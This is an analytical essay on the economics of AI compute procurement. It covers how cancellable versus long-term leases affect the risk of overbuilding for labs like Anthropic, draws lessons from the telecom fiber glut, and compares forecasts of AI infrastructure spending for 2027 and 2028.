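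In The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, says Anthropic has "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations". Its stock market listing improved that liquidity, raising about $81 billion before trading began on November 19, so the company can probably keep paying for a while after a stall. A court would enforce a "non-cancelable" commitment, but the two sides can always agree to change it. If Anthropic can't pay, a supplier may prefer to renegotiate, particularly Google or Amazon, which own shares in the company.

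The losses would also fall on few companies, because two labs account for so much of the cloud companies' backlog. Robert Leitao, managing partner of the bank Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that the financing is "quite a concentrated bet" on the two labs' revenue.

### When the supplier cancels

The SpaceX contracts let SpaceX leave on the same terms as Anthropic. Musk wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's", according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out, but said SpaceX might need the compute back if compute became very scarce.

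A lab would gain from cancelling when compute is cheap and plentiful, while a supplier would gain from cancelling when compute is scarce and another customer will pay more. SpaceX has another reason to want its chips back, since it trains models that compete with Anthropic's. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months, instead of its usual 12 to 18, to replace compute that costs it $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic would have to buy much of the replacement compute through expensive short-term deals or do less research.

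The Broadcom leases don't carry this risk, because neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults. Anthropic can therefore count on that capacity during a shortage, but it will have to pay for it even in a glut.

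## How much overbuilding a notice period allows

A lab can end up with several times the compute it needs even if it reacts to a slowdown within a year. Suppose its compute matches demand, and both have been multiplying by a factor g each year. Growth in demand then falls to h. The lab takes d years to notice, and it can't stop the capacity due in the n years after that. Its compute keeps growing at the old rate all that time, so at the peak:

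capacity / demand = (g/h)^(d + n)

This is an illustration with simplified growth rates, not a forecast. The table shows the result for a lab whose compute triples each year.

| Time until capacity stops growing (d + n) | Demand stops growing | Demand grows 1.5× a year | Demand doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 1.7× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 1 year | 3× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 1.5 years | 5.2× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
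| 2 years | 9× | 4× | 2.3× |

If demand keeps growing, it eventually fills the surplus. After a two-year delay, that takes another 14 months if demand doubles each year. If demand grows 1.5-fold a year, it takes almost three and a half years, which is most of a five-year lease.

In the formula, h is the factor by which customers' compute needs grow, which can differ a lot from growth in their usage. If customers buy twice as many tokens but better software halves the compute per token, h is 1.

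Longer lead times increase the surplus a lab could be left with. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in compute to add about a year to lead times, and if compute grows threefold a year, an extra year triples the possible surplus. Recent projects suggest that the added time is at most about six months, but six months would still multiply the possible surplus by 1.7.

Anthropic's projected capacity grows more slowly than the table assumes, from about 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 9.5 a year later and 15 at the end of 2028. If demand froze at the end of 2026 and Anthropic could stop none of those deliveries, after two years it would have three times the compute it needed, instead of nine times. It would also start from a shortage, and if customers already wanted a quarter more than it could serve, its compute would peak at 2.4 times demand.

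Anthropic could also reduce a surplus by leaving SpaceX, which it can do on 90 days' notice from 2027. SpaceX accounts for more than a third of the yearly cost of Anthropic's five largest deals. Dropping it would remove the surplus if capacity had reached about 1.6 times demand, which is what eight months of growth at the projected 2027 pace would create. A stall takes about six months to detect and the notice period adds three, so leaving SpaceX would offset most of the surplus built up over those nine months. It wouldn't offset the capacity that keeps arriving afterwards under contracts Anthropic can't cancel.

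### How long the lab has to pay

The cost of overbuilding depends on the notice period as well as the size of the surplus. At Amodei's price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, an unused gigawatt costs about $2.5 billion to $3.8 billion if the lease can be cancelled on 90 days' notice, and $50 billion to $75 billion over a full five-year lease.

The next table combines the two effects for a lab whose capacity has been tripling each year when demand stops growing at 5 gigawatts. A gigawatt costs $12.5 billion a year. With a notice period, the lab pays for surplus capacity as the surplus builds up and for 90 days after it peaks. With leases, the lab pays for each surplus gigawatt for five years.

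| Time until capacity stops growing | Surplus at the peak | Total cost with 90 days' notice | Total cost with five-year leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 3.7 GW | $22 billion | $229 billion |
| 1 year | 10 GW | $83 billion | $625 billion |
| 2 years | 40 GW | $455 billion | $2.5 trillion |

A lab that takes a full year to stop expanding, but can then end its leases on 90 days' notice, loses less than half as much as a lab that stops within six months but has five-year leases. So how long a lab must keep paying can matter more than how quickly it notices the slowdown.

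In practice, no lab could reach the 40-gigawatt surplus in the last row. Amodei expects the whole industry to add that much in 2027, and suppliers couldn't deliver it all to one customer.

### Amodei's example, worked through

In the example Amodei gave Patel, Anthropic plans for its revenue to grow tenfold a year from $10 billion in early 2026, and orders $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027. The table shows what happens when that compute arrives, assuming all revenue goes towards the bill.

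| What revenue does | Revenue at the end of 2027 | Bill compared with revenue | Money missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold a year, as planned | $1 trillion | 1× | none |
| Grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | 4× | about $400 billion over ten months |
| Follows the plan a year late | $100 billion | 10× | about $610 billion over twelve months |
| Reaches $800 billion and stops | $800 billion | 1.25× | $200 billion a year for five years |

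The fivefold case matches the formula, since (10/5)^2 is 4. In that case and in the late one, revenue reaches $1 trillion within a year of the compute's arrival, but Anthropic would first need hundreds of billions of dollars in outside funding. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141.1 billion in total by June 30, 2026. A lab could therefore be right about where AI revenue is heading and still go bankrupt because it was a year too early.

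Amodei's claim that nothing could save a company with $800 billion of revenue is less convincing. If revenue were still growing tenfold a year, it would close the gap in about five weeks, and lenders would probably cover a delay that short. The company would be in serious trouble only if growth slowed sharply or stopped.

Events since then support his caution about 2027, even though 2026 went well. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, close to the tenfold plan. Mowshowitz quotes a forecaster who had bet against tenfold growth that year and, in October, gave himself only about a 30 percent chance of winning. But Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to be $136 billion in 2027. If Anthropic had ordered $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027, its very good sales in 2026 would not have been enough to save it.

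### Why he orders less than his forecast implies

Amodei is much surer about the technology than about how soon revenue will follow. He compared the delay to the time it takes to distribute vaccines. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to get the polio vaccine to the most remote places after half a century. A drug that AI invents would also have to be manufactured and approved by regulators before it earned anything.

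A lab that buys too little compute loses some profit, while one that buys too much can lose the whole company. Economists have a standard formula for a seller who must buy stock before knowing demand. The seller should order enough to meet demand with a probability of:

probability = cost of one unit too few / (cost of one unit too few + cost of one unit too many)

In Amodei's toy model, a dollar of inference compute brings in three dollars of revenue. Ordering a dollar too little therefore costs the lab about $2 of profit, if it can buy more compute a year later. Ordering a dollar a year too much costs $0.25 if the lab can cancel on 90 days' notice and $5 if it has signed a five-year lease. By its own forecast of demand, the lab should order enough to have an 89 percent chance of meeting that demand with the notice period, but only a 29 percent chance with the lease.

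Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around roughly the 10th percentile of its forecasts. By this formula, that makes sense if a dollar of surplus compute costs $18, far more than the lease. That cost is plausible if it includes the risk of bankruptcy, because shareholders would then lose everything the company might have earned later.

He also sees two protections against ordering too much compute. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which he considers less fickle than consumers, and its margins leave room for error. He told Patel that the company had bought enough to benefit from "pretty strong upside worlds", though not from a full tenfold increase every year.

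### Patel's objection

Patel found this caution hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecasts. He said that if AI were about to match a country of geniuses, he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run it. If JPMorgan or Moderna were slow to hire the geniuses, he argued, the geniuses could start their own companies and do AI research to improve the next models.

Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more benefit than buying $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt before benefiting.

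The geniuses would not earn money as soon as the lab switched them on, so Patel's objection is not decisive. New companies need time to find customers, and Patel himself allowed a year for clinical trials. At $1 trillion a year, a one-year wait costs $1 trillion. A lab could raise money much more easily once it could demonstrate such a system, but it has to order the compute before then.

Patel also argued that Amodei was buying compute as if he thought trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei rejected this. He had already pointed out that the industry was on course to spend trillions of dollars a year on compute by 2028 or 2029. His caution is about how much one company can safely owe, so it is compatible with very fast growth for the industry.

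### When many companies leave at once

A notice period limits how much a lab owes if it cancels, but the industry still has the same number of chips afterward. When Microsoft dropped data center leases in 2025, Google and Meta took over some of the space. If demand slowed at every lab, several might give notice in the same few months, and owners would have to compete for the few customers who still wanted more compute.

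Rents could then fall very low. A lab pays about $12 billion a year to rent a gigawatt of compute, and the electricity costs roughly $1 billion. An owner with no better offer would lose less by accepting a fifth of the old rent than by switching the chips off, even though that rent wouldn't cover the loan.

A lab with a long lease could try to rent its surplus to someone else, but it would face the same low prices. Dylan Patel estimated that an H100 once rented for $2 an hour would rent for $0.70 in 2027 if new chips were plentiful. At that price, a lab would recover 35 percent of its rent, and a surplus gigawatt on a five-year lease would still cost it $33 billion to $49 billion. It would recover less if many labs tried this at once.

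Owners can lose money even if no one cancels. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, says in Marketplace's *Tech stocks fall over concerns about data center debt* (2025) that large technology companies can pay their rent for now, but a contract may run for only five years, and nobody knows what the data center will be worth after that. At Foxconn's prices, everything in a gigawatt site other than the racks costs about $15 billion. With interest at 6 percent, an owner receiving $1.9 billion a year toward that amount still has about $9 billion to recover when a five-year lease ends.

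### Lenders may stop first

Cancellation rights worry lenders. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* draws on interviews with more than 30 people involved in financing data centers, all of whom said that raising money had become much harder within months. One of the main reasons was fear that a large customer might leave. One hedge fund turned down a deal because the customer could leave if the project was more than three months late. Oracle added to these worries in October 2026, when it sought to defer payments if a huge data center in New Mexico fell behind schedule.

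An exit clause that protects a lab makes its supplier's loans more expensive. At least 18 data center financings in the riskier parts of the debt market now yield 10 percent or more. The highest-rated data center bonds now yield nearly 7 percent, up from less than 5 percent at the start of 2026. A supplier that pays more to borrow will charge more for compute or insist on a longer contract.

Lenders are pulling back mainly from smaller companies and weaker projects, though they have also refused some large companies. Sales of securities backed by American data centers fell 19.9 percent from a year earlier over the latest three months, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*. But hyperscalers had already issued $296 billion of bonds in 2026, more than the $250 billion Goldman Sachs had forecast for the whole year. In December 2025,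 Oracle's main backer declined to finance a $10 billion, one-gigawatt site in Michigan, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025).

If lenders stop lending before demand slows, the industry builds less and ends up with a smaller surplus. But stopping can cause a crisis that a slowdown in demand alone wouldn't have caused, because a company with half-finished buildings needs new loans to complete them. Labs have a similar weakness. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its revenue depends mostly on usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could strain its cash and make defaults more likely.

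Some of the losses could also fall on insurers. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that banks now pass some of the risk on their data center loans to insurers, typically 20 to 50 percent of a loan. More than 70 insurers offer such cover for large projects, up from a handful ten years ago. This makes the banks safer but doesn't reduce the total loss if tenants leave.

### Why a lab might wait to cancel

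A lab that gives up compute too early may need a year or more to replace it, and rivals can win its customers in that time. The pressure to keep up is strong. Amodei described his spending as cautious in February 2026, but he also said Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to the biggest players. Amazon was planning to spend $200 billion that year and Alphabet up to $185 billion, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026).

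Waiting to cancel can make sense. Keeping an unneeded gigawatt for three more months costs $2.5 billion to $3.8 billion. If the lab cancels and demand then recovers, it loses about $20 billion to $30 billion of profit in the year it takes to replace the gigawatt, again assuming three dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on inference compute. By this rough calculation, the lab should wait if it sees more than about a one in eight chance that demand will recover within those three months.

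A right to cancel limits overbuilding only if labs use it, and every lab has good reasons to use it late. If all of them wait three extra months to cancel while their capacity is growing threefold a year, the industry ends up with about a third more compute than it would otherwise have had.

### What surplus compute is still worth

Compute that customers don't need can go to research. If the lab in Amodei's toy model triples its $100 billion of compute but revenue stays at $150 billion, research gets $250 billion instead of $50 billion, or five times as much. At threefold annual growth, that increase would normally take a year and a half.

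The lab would also lose $150 billion a year. The extra research would be worth it only if it produced models that earned much more before the money ran out. That could happen if sales had slowed because the models weren't yet good enough. It would be less likely if customers already had models that did the job and only wanted lower prices, as Ramp's Eric Glyman suggested about tasks such as accounting.

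Old chips would also keep some of their value in a slump, because chip makers would have less reason to release new models as quickly, so existing ones would take longer to become obsolete. But how much owners could earn from them would depend on how soon demand recovered. If demand took three and a half years to absorb the surplus, many of the chips would be near the end of their planned lives by then.

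Labs with few long contracts might even benefit from a glut. A slowdown would make compute cheap, and a lab that could leave its old agreements could rent more for the same money. The cloud companies would suffer most, because they need years of rent to recover what they paid. A lab with long leases would suffer too, since its rivals would pay much less for chips.

### The fiber glut of 1996 to 2001

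Telecom companies made a similar mistake with the fiber-optic cables that carry internet and telephone traffic between cities. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997 and the start of the bust to 2000. New technology and new regulations had made the market very hard to forecast, and most forecasts were badly wrong.

In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko calculated how far fiber capacity outgrew demand in the United States. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fiber grew about fivefold, and with better equipment each fiber could carry about 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Demand grew about fourfold, so the ratio of potential capacity to demand rose about 125-fold.

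The builders went wrong partly because they applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only 10 percent of long-distance capacity and was growing about 100 percent a year. Private data lines and similar services used 45 percent and were growing 40 percent a year. Telephone calls used the other 45 percent and were growing 10 percent a year. Over four years, that gives:

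0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.45 × 1.1^4 ≈ 4

They also believed that the internet was growing much faster than it was. The usual claim, as Odlyzko recounts in *Internet growth*, was that traffic doubled every three or four months. If traffic had doubled every four months, it would have grown eightfold a year, and total demand would have risen about 410-fold by the end of 2001. A 500-fold increase in capacity would then have been about right.

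The claim was once nearly true. By Odlyzko's estimates, traffic on the main American internet networks grew about 90-fold from December 1994 to December 1996, or nearly tenfold a year. After that it roughly doubled each year. But in September 2000 an executive of UUNET, a large internet network company, was still saying that usage had doubled every three months for five years.

Odlyzko and his colleague K. G. Coffman had published better estimates of the internet's real growth two years earlier, in 1998. The crash came when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded demand, according to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001). In terms of the formula at the start of this section, the detection lag was at least two years, and the companies couldn't cancel fiber that was already in the ground.

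Even a correct forecast of demand didn't guarantee survival. Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, correctly assumed that traffic would double each year, but it also assumed that competitors would struggle to get the special fiber, ships and permits. Competitors got all three, and their new cables contributed to Global Crossing's collapse.

Shareholders, lenders and equipment makers bore most of the loss. Worldwide, the telecom industry ran up more than $1 trillion of debt and its shares lost $4 trillion in value, according to Noam (2006). Network companies halved their investment, and the telecom equipment business collapsed. A transatlantic cable that 360networks had built for $850 million sold for $18 million. Customers kept paying for service. Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World* shows that American telecom revenue rose to $302 billion in 2001 and fell by only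 2.7 percent the following year.

The AI industry is in some ways in a better position than the telecom companies were. Its chips are busy, and Anthropic says it could use more of them. Limited supplies of power and chips also make a 500-fold increase in capacity over four years impossible. If demand froze, Anthropic could face a three-times surplus, far smaller than the telecom companies' 125-times surplus.

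But fiber can sit unused for much longer than chips can. If demand doubles every year, it takes seven years to fill a 125-fold surplus. The cables would still work by then, but chips would have reached the end of a five-year life. Equipment makers are at risk in both cases because they depend on their customers continuing to expand. If AI companies stopped adding compute, Nvidia and its suppliers could sell them only replacements for old chips.

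## Forecasts of compute growth for 2027 and 2028

Most analysts who published a forecast for 2027 in late 2026 expect spending on AI infrastructure to grow by 40 to 60 percent that year. Forecasts for 2028 vary far more. The bank UBS expects spending to barely rise, Amodei expects the industry to build about three times as many gigawatts as in 2027, and the harshest critics expect the buildout to collapse.

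### Spending forecasts from late 2026

On November 2, 2026, UBS forecast that AI capex would rise 40 percent in 2027 and only 7 percent in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. The consensus among analysts who follow the hyperscalers is similar. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capex jumping to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

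The research firm TrendForce, which counts nine cloud companies, is more optimistic and recently raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50 to 60 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The ratings agency Moody's thinks spending by five hyperscalers and CoreWeave could pass $1 trillion in 2027 and doesn't predict a fall in demand, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. The research firm Gartner forecasts spending on AI servers separately, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

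| Forecaster | What the figure covers | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | AI capex | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| TrendForce | capex of nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese | 957 | over 1,500 | no figure |
| Analysts' consensus | hyperscaler capex | 777 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Moody's | capex of five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | over 800 | over 1,000 | no figure |
| Gartner | AI servers | 528 | 957 | no figure |

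Some of the extra spending will only cover higher prices. Gartner cites "memflation", its word for the effect of memory costs on server prices. TrendForce also expects higher component costs to raise average rack prices, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). A 60 percent rise in spending will therefore buy less extra compute than it would have a few years ago.

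### Amodei's forecast of continued tripling

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the industry might build 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027, 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the spending UBS forecasts would pay for 28 gigawatts in 2027 and 30 in 2028. The two forecasts nearly agree about 2027 but differ by more than a factor of three for 2028. The agreement about 2027 is partly luck, because Amodei started from 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, while UBS's $1 trillion for that year would pay for 20.

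Amodei was extrapolating a trend in reply to Patel, who had argued that anyone who expects a country of geniuses within one to three years should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029, given that the world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages. Amodei answered that the industry as a whole was heading for multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029. His numbers are consistent with that. The capacity built from 2026 to 2028 would come to nearly 150 gigawatts and cost $1.5 trillion to $2.2 trillion a year to use. Adding 300 gigawatts in 2029 would raise the annual cost to between $4.5 trillion and $6.7 trillion.

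Paying for the construction is harder. The 100 gigawatts of 2028 would cost $5 trillion, or about 4 percent of the world economy at its 2025 size, and the 300 gigawatts of 2029 would cost 13 percent. Goldman Sachs puts worldwide AI investment at 0.9 percent of GDP in 2026 and 1.4 percent in 2028, and compares its estimates with earlier investment booms that peaked at 2 to 5 percent. Annual tripling would put spending near the top of that range in 2028 and far above it in 2029. Amodei told Patel that training budgets must eventually level off because "at some point you run out of money in the economy".

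### Epoch AI's two arguments for a slowdown

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that longer lead times would slow the growth of AI labs' compute. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace a lab would own or rent $1 trillion worth by about 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI estimated, reaching $1 trillion would take until about 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. It thought the compute used in individual training runs could still keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, if labs gave training a larger share of their total.

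In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that within a few years the leading labs would no longer be able to grow faster than the industry as a whole. It thinks fourfold growth would be feasible after that only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth, because capex is already near 1 percent of world output. It doesn't say in which year the slowdown would come, and it warns that rapid capex growth after 2026 is not guaranteed.

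### The price of a training system

*Slowdown After 2028* extrapolates the rising cost of the largest AI training systems. At the recent pace, one would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay considers the 2028 cost borderline plausible and the 2030 cost out of reach unless AI becomes far more useful. Once spending stops rising, growth in their compute falls from 3.55-fold a year towards the 1.4-fold that better chips provide. By 2028 the largest system would have about 2,000 times as much compute as the one used to train GPT-4. The next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

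Lower chip prices would shorten that wait only a little. Removing Nvidia's entire profit might cut the cost of a system by 60 percent, which is equivalent to less than three years of growth at 1.4-fold a year.

Growth might also slow before funding runs out. If the trend continued, the largest training system of 2028 would draw about 5 gigawatts, but the plans known in late 2025 implied about 2. Two gigawatts might still be enough to keep training compute on trend if labs train their largest models with 8-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's Rubin chips prioritize. Each gigawatt could then do two to four times as much training as expected. The largest sites do seem to be growing more slowly, at about 2.2-fold a year if Meta's Hyperion is the largest in January 2028.

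A lab's total compute can still grow quickly, since it also needs chips for customers and experiments. In a 2026 discussion with Nesov, who wrote the essay, the working figures were over 4 gigawatts for OpenAI at the end of 2026 and about 10 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2027. These figures are close to the labs' reported plans.

### The supply of chips

Patel split the growth in compute into three sources in a mid-2026 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast:

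1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new chip factories) × 1.8 (capacity taken from other devices) ≈ 3

The first two sources are hard to speed up. Factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, and Patel expects a shortage of these machines to limit new factories through at least 2030. The third source will run out. AI chips use about 60 percent of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometer process (N3), and Patel expects that share to reach 86 percent by the end of 2027.

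If the share rises that far in one year, the third factor is 1.43 and compute grows 2.4-fold. A further rise from 86 to 100 percent would allow at most 1.95-fold growth for one more year. After that, only the first two factors remain, and they give 1.7-fold growth. This calculation is rough because N3 is just one process and chip designers will move to newer ones. But it suggests that compute can't keep tripling through 2028 even if customers and lenders want it to.

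More money would then mostly raise prices. Patel calculates that if an H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the short-term rate. Capex and revenue could then keep growing fast while compute growth slowed. As an objection to his own forecast, Patel cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who bet in 1980 that a basket of metals would become more expensive over the decade and lost because people found ways to economise. Patel thinks compute will respond less easily than metals did.

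### The case for a collapse

The technology writer Ed Zitron makes the fullest case in *The AI Demand Bubble*, an essay from the summer of 2026. He starts with the customers of the big cloud companies. A Barclays analyst estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic provide 73 percent of Amazon's AI revenue, and Wells Fargo's estimate for Microsoft is similar. UBS expects the two labs to provide nearly half of Google's total cloud revenue in 2027, counting both AI and non-AI revenue.

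Zitron argues that the labs can pay only because investors, including the same cloud companies, keep giving them money. If other large customers existed, he says, they would appear in the analysts' forecasts. He estimates that the $1 trillion of chips Nvidia expects to sell through 2027 comes to about 40 gigawatts and needs $435 billion a year in revenue. Analysts expect Amazon, Google and Microsoft to earn about $304 billion from AI in fiscal 2027, including $197 billion from the labs. If one or both labs failed, he thinks 40 to 73 percent of AI revenue and compute demand would disappear. He expects the cloud companies to admit within a year or two that they have overbuilt.

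Zitron is right that demand is dangerously concentrated. But he treats the labs as the final users of the chips, when they resell much of the compute to customers, who pay OpenAI and Anthropic about $130 billion a year. His revenue comparison also leaves out Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX, all of which buy Nvidia's chips. The 73 percent figure for Amazon is disputed, and Zitron himself mentions a UBS estimate of 59 percent for 2026 and 55 percent for 2027. His doubts about whether the labs can pay apply more to OpenAI, which loses over $10 billion a quarter, than to Anthropic, which made an operating profit in the second quarter.

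He also claims that many of the chips aren't running. Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* estimates that data centers with only 3 gigawatts of computers came online in 2025, while Nvidia was selling about 1.6 gigawatts of chips every quarter. The 3-gigawatt estimate looks too low if it covers the world, since OpenAI alone added 1.3 gigawatts that year. A smaller backlog of uninstalled chips is plausible, because many data centers open late.

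Gartner forecasts that server spending will rise 81 percent in 2027. But it also warned in October that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could lose value by 2030, and that over 80 percent of neoclouds would cease to be independent. UBS also expects trouble mainly among neoclouds, which account for only about 8 percent of AI capex.

FutureSearch, a forecasting group, gave an AI capex pullback a 13 percent chance in the summer of 2026. It found that companies cancelling projects were generally moving the money and capacity to other sites.

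### How the older forecasts have done

Forecasters have mostly been too low, often by a lot.

| Forecast | Made in | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex falls 20–30% in 2026 | April 2025 | on course to rise 87% |
| OpenAI's compute spending grows 2.2-fold a year | 2025 | about threefold in 2026 |
| Yearly data center funding needs pass $1.4 trillion in 2030 | 2025 | UBS expects $1.4 trillion of AI capex in 2027 |
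| AI capex of $539 billion in 2026 and $629 billion in 2027 | January 2026 | consensus of $777 billion and $1.1 trillion |
| Hyperscaler capex keeps growing 70% a year | May 2026 | 118% in the third quarter |

The first forecast is from Jander (2025), who expected in *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026* that companies would pause buying while they absorbed their earlier purchases, as they had after previous booms. The second and fifth are from Epoch AI. The third is a JPMorgan estimate that the Institute for New Economic Thinking cites, and the fourth is from Goldman Sachs, as reported by Fortune (2026).

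Epoch AI's 2035 date for $1 trillion worth of compute also looks much too late. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion pays for 20 gigawatts. OpenAI's target for the end of 2027 is more than half of that, and Anthropic would pass 20 gigawatts in 2028 if it took the extra 10 gigawatts from SpaceX. Some of this planned capacity will be late, but a seven-year delay seems very unlikely.

The forecasts missed mainly because revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, and companies raised their orders to match. The critics' record on revenue is poor too. In a Carnegie Endowment interview from November 2025, Zitron objected that nobody knew how much of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses. The company has since reported thousands of large customers. In July 2026, *Portents Of Doom* called the labs' market projections vastly optimistic and said that cutting subsidies would expose weak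 demand. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by about a quarter over the next three months.

Pessimistic forecasts have been more accurate about compute than about capex. Growth in the world's stock of AI compute slowed to 2.6-fold a year while capex growth was speeding up. Forecasts for 2028 and later can't be tested yet, but analysts tend to predict that growth will slow the year after next. In January 2026 Goldman expected capex to rise only 17 percent in 2027, and the consensus is now about 42 percent. UBS's forecast of almost no growth in 2028 may reflect the same tendency.

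### What the disagreement comes down to

The supply of memory, chips and powered buildings largely determines how much compute the industry can install in 2027, so even a forecaster who expects unlimited demand has little reason to predict much more than that supply allows. Moody's reports that buyers have already booked nearly all the memory for AI systems in 2027 and 2028.

The six companies that Moody's studied generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June 2026, less than they will spend in 2026 and far less than they plan to spend in 2027. The five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of adjusted debt and another $2.8 trillion of commitments that this debt figure mostly excludes. Moody's thinks that most of them can borrow more, but that higher financing costs could eventually slow their spending. JPMorgan doubted in 2025 that markets could supply $1.4 trillion a year.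 Companies' own cash flow has grown since then, but it won't be clear until 2027 whether it has grown enough.

Forecasters disagree most about the size of the market. Amodei finds it hard to see how AI revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. Zitron sees almost no demand beyond two labs that can't pay their bills. UBS's forecast fits an industry that earns enough to keep spending $1.5 trillion a year but not enough to keep increasing that spending.

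Beyond 2028, compute growth depends on how much AI speeds up the economy. Even if the economy grew 10 to 20 percent a year, as Amodei forecasts, new compute would grow only 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year, rather than tripling, if compute spending stayed at a constant share of output and chips kept improving 1.49-fold a year. Faster growth would require spending a growing share of world output on compute.

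### What to watch in 2027

The most useful numbers will come in the fall of 2027, when large companies start describing their 2028 budgets. Amodei's figure of 100 gigawatts would require about $5 trillion of spending, so guidance totaling $2 trillion would rule it out and also show that UBS's forecast was too low.

| Observation in 2027 | Gigawatts keep tripling | Supply is the limit | Financing is the limit | Demand is the limit |
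|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex guidance for 2028 | several trillion dollars | rises, mostly because of prices | weaker borrowers cut first | most companies cut |
| New site starts | close to 100 GW under way by December | held back by power and equipment | developers with tenants can't get loans | developers can't find tenants |
| Cancellation notices | few | few, and others take the capacity | from owners who can't finish buildings | from several labs at once |
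| Chip rental prices | steady or rising | rising | high, because fewer chips arrive | falling |

Rental prices are especially useful because they distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of customers. A fall in the price of old chips alone would be weak evidence against continued growth, since new chips normally make old ones cheaper. A fall in rental prices for the newest chips would be much stronger evidence.

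Anthropic's contract with SpaceX will be the first large test of cancellation. If Anthropic leaves in the spring and another lab takes the chips at a similar price, the industry's demand is intact, but if SpaceX has to offer a large discount, demand has probably weakened.

UBS would expect a turning point if the labs' revenue growth slowed a lot, if cloud companies used less of their chip capacity, or if cheaper AI failed to attract enough extra use. It would also reconsider if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for compute, or if larger investments stopped producing better models. Alphabet and Meta both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so their guidance will be an early sign of whether investors are losing patience.

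### What a plateau would do to AI progress

If spending levels off, the world's stock of compute still grows, because companies keep buying new chips every year and those chips keep getting better. The table shows how fast the stock would grow in four cases. It starts from 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 33 million of them sold that year, and assumes that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year. The first case instead assumes that the gigawatts triple and energy efficiency improves 1.34-fold.

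| What happens to spending | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatts built keep tripling | 3.5× | 3.9× | 4.0× |
| UBS's forecast, then flat | 2.3× | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| Flat from 2026 | 1.9× | 1.7× | 1.6× |
| Falls 30% in 2027, then flat | 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.6× |

These are illustrations, and they leave out retired chips. In them, compute keeps growing even after a deep cut in spending, but by the end of 2028 the world has about a fifth as much as it would if the tripling continued.

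*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI's abilities. It measures those abilities by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

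In their model, ability depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and researchers improve A by running experiments with compute E:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A slowdown in compute therefore makes training runs smaller and also slows algorithmic progress. If C and E grow together, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

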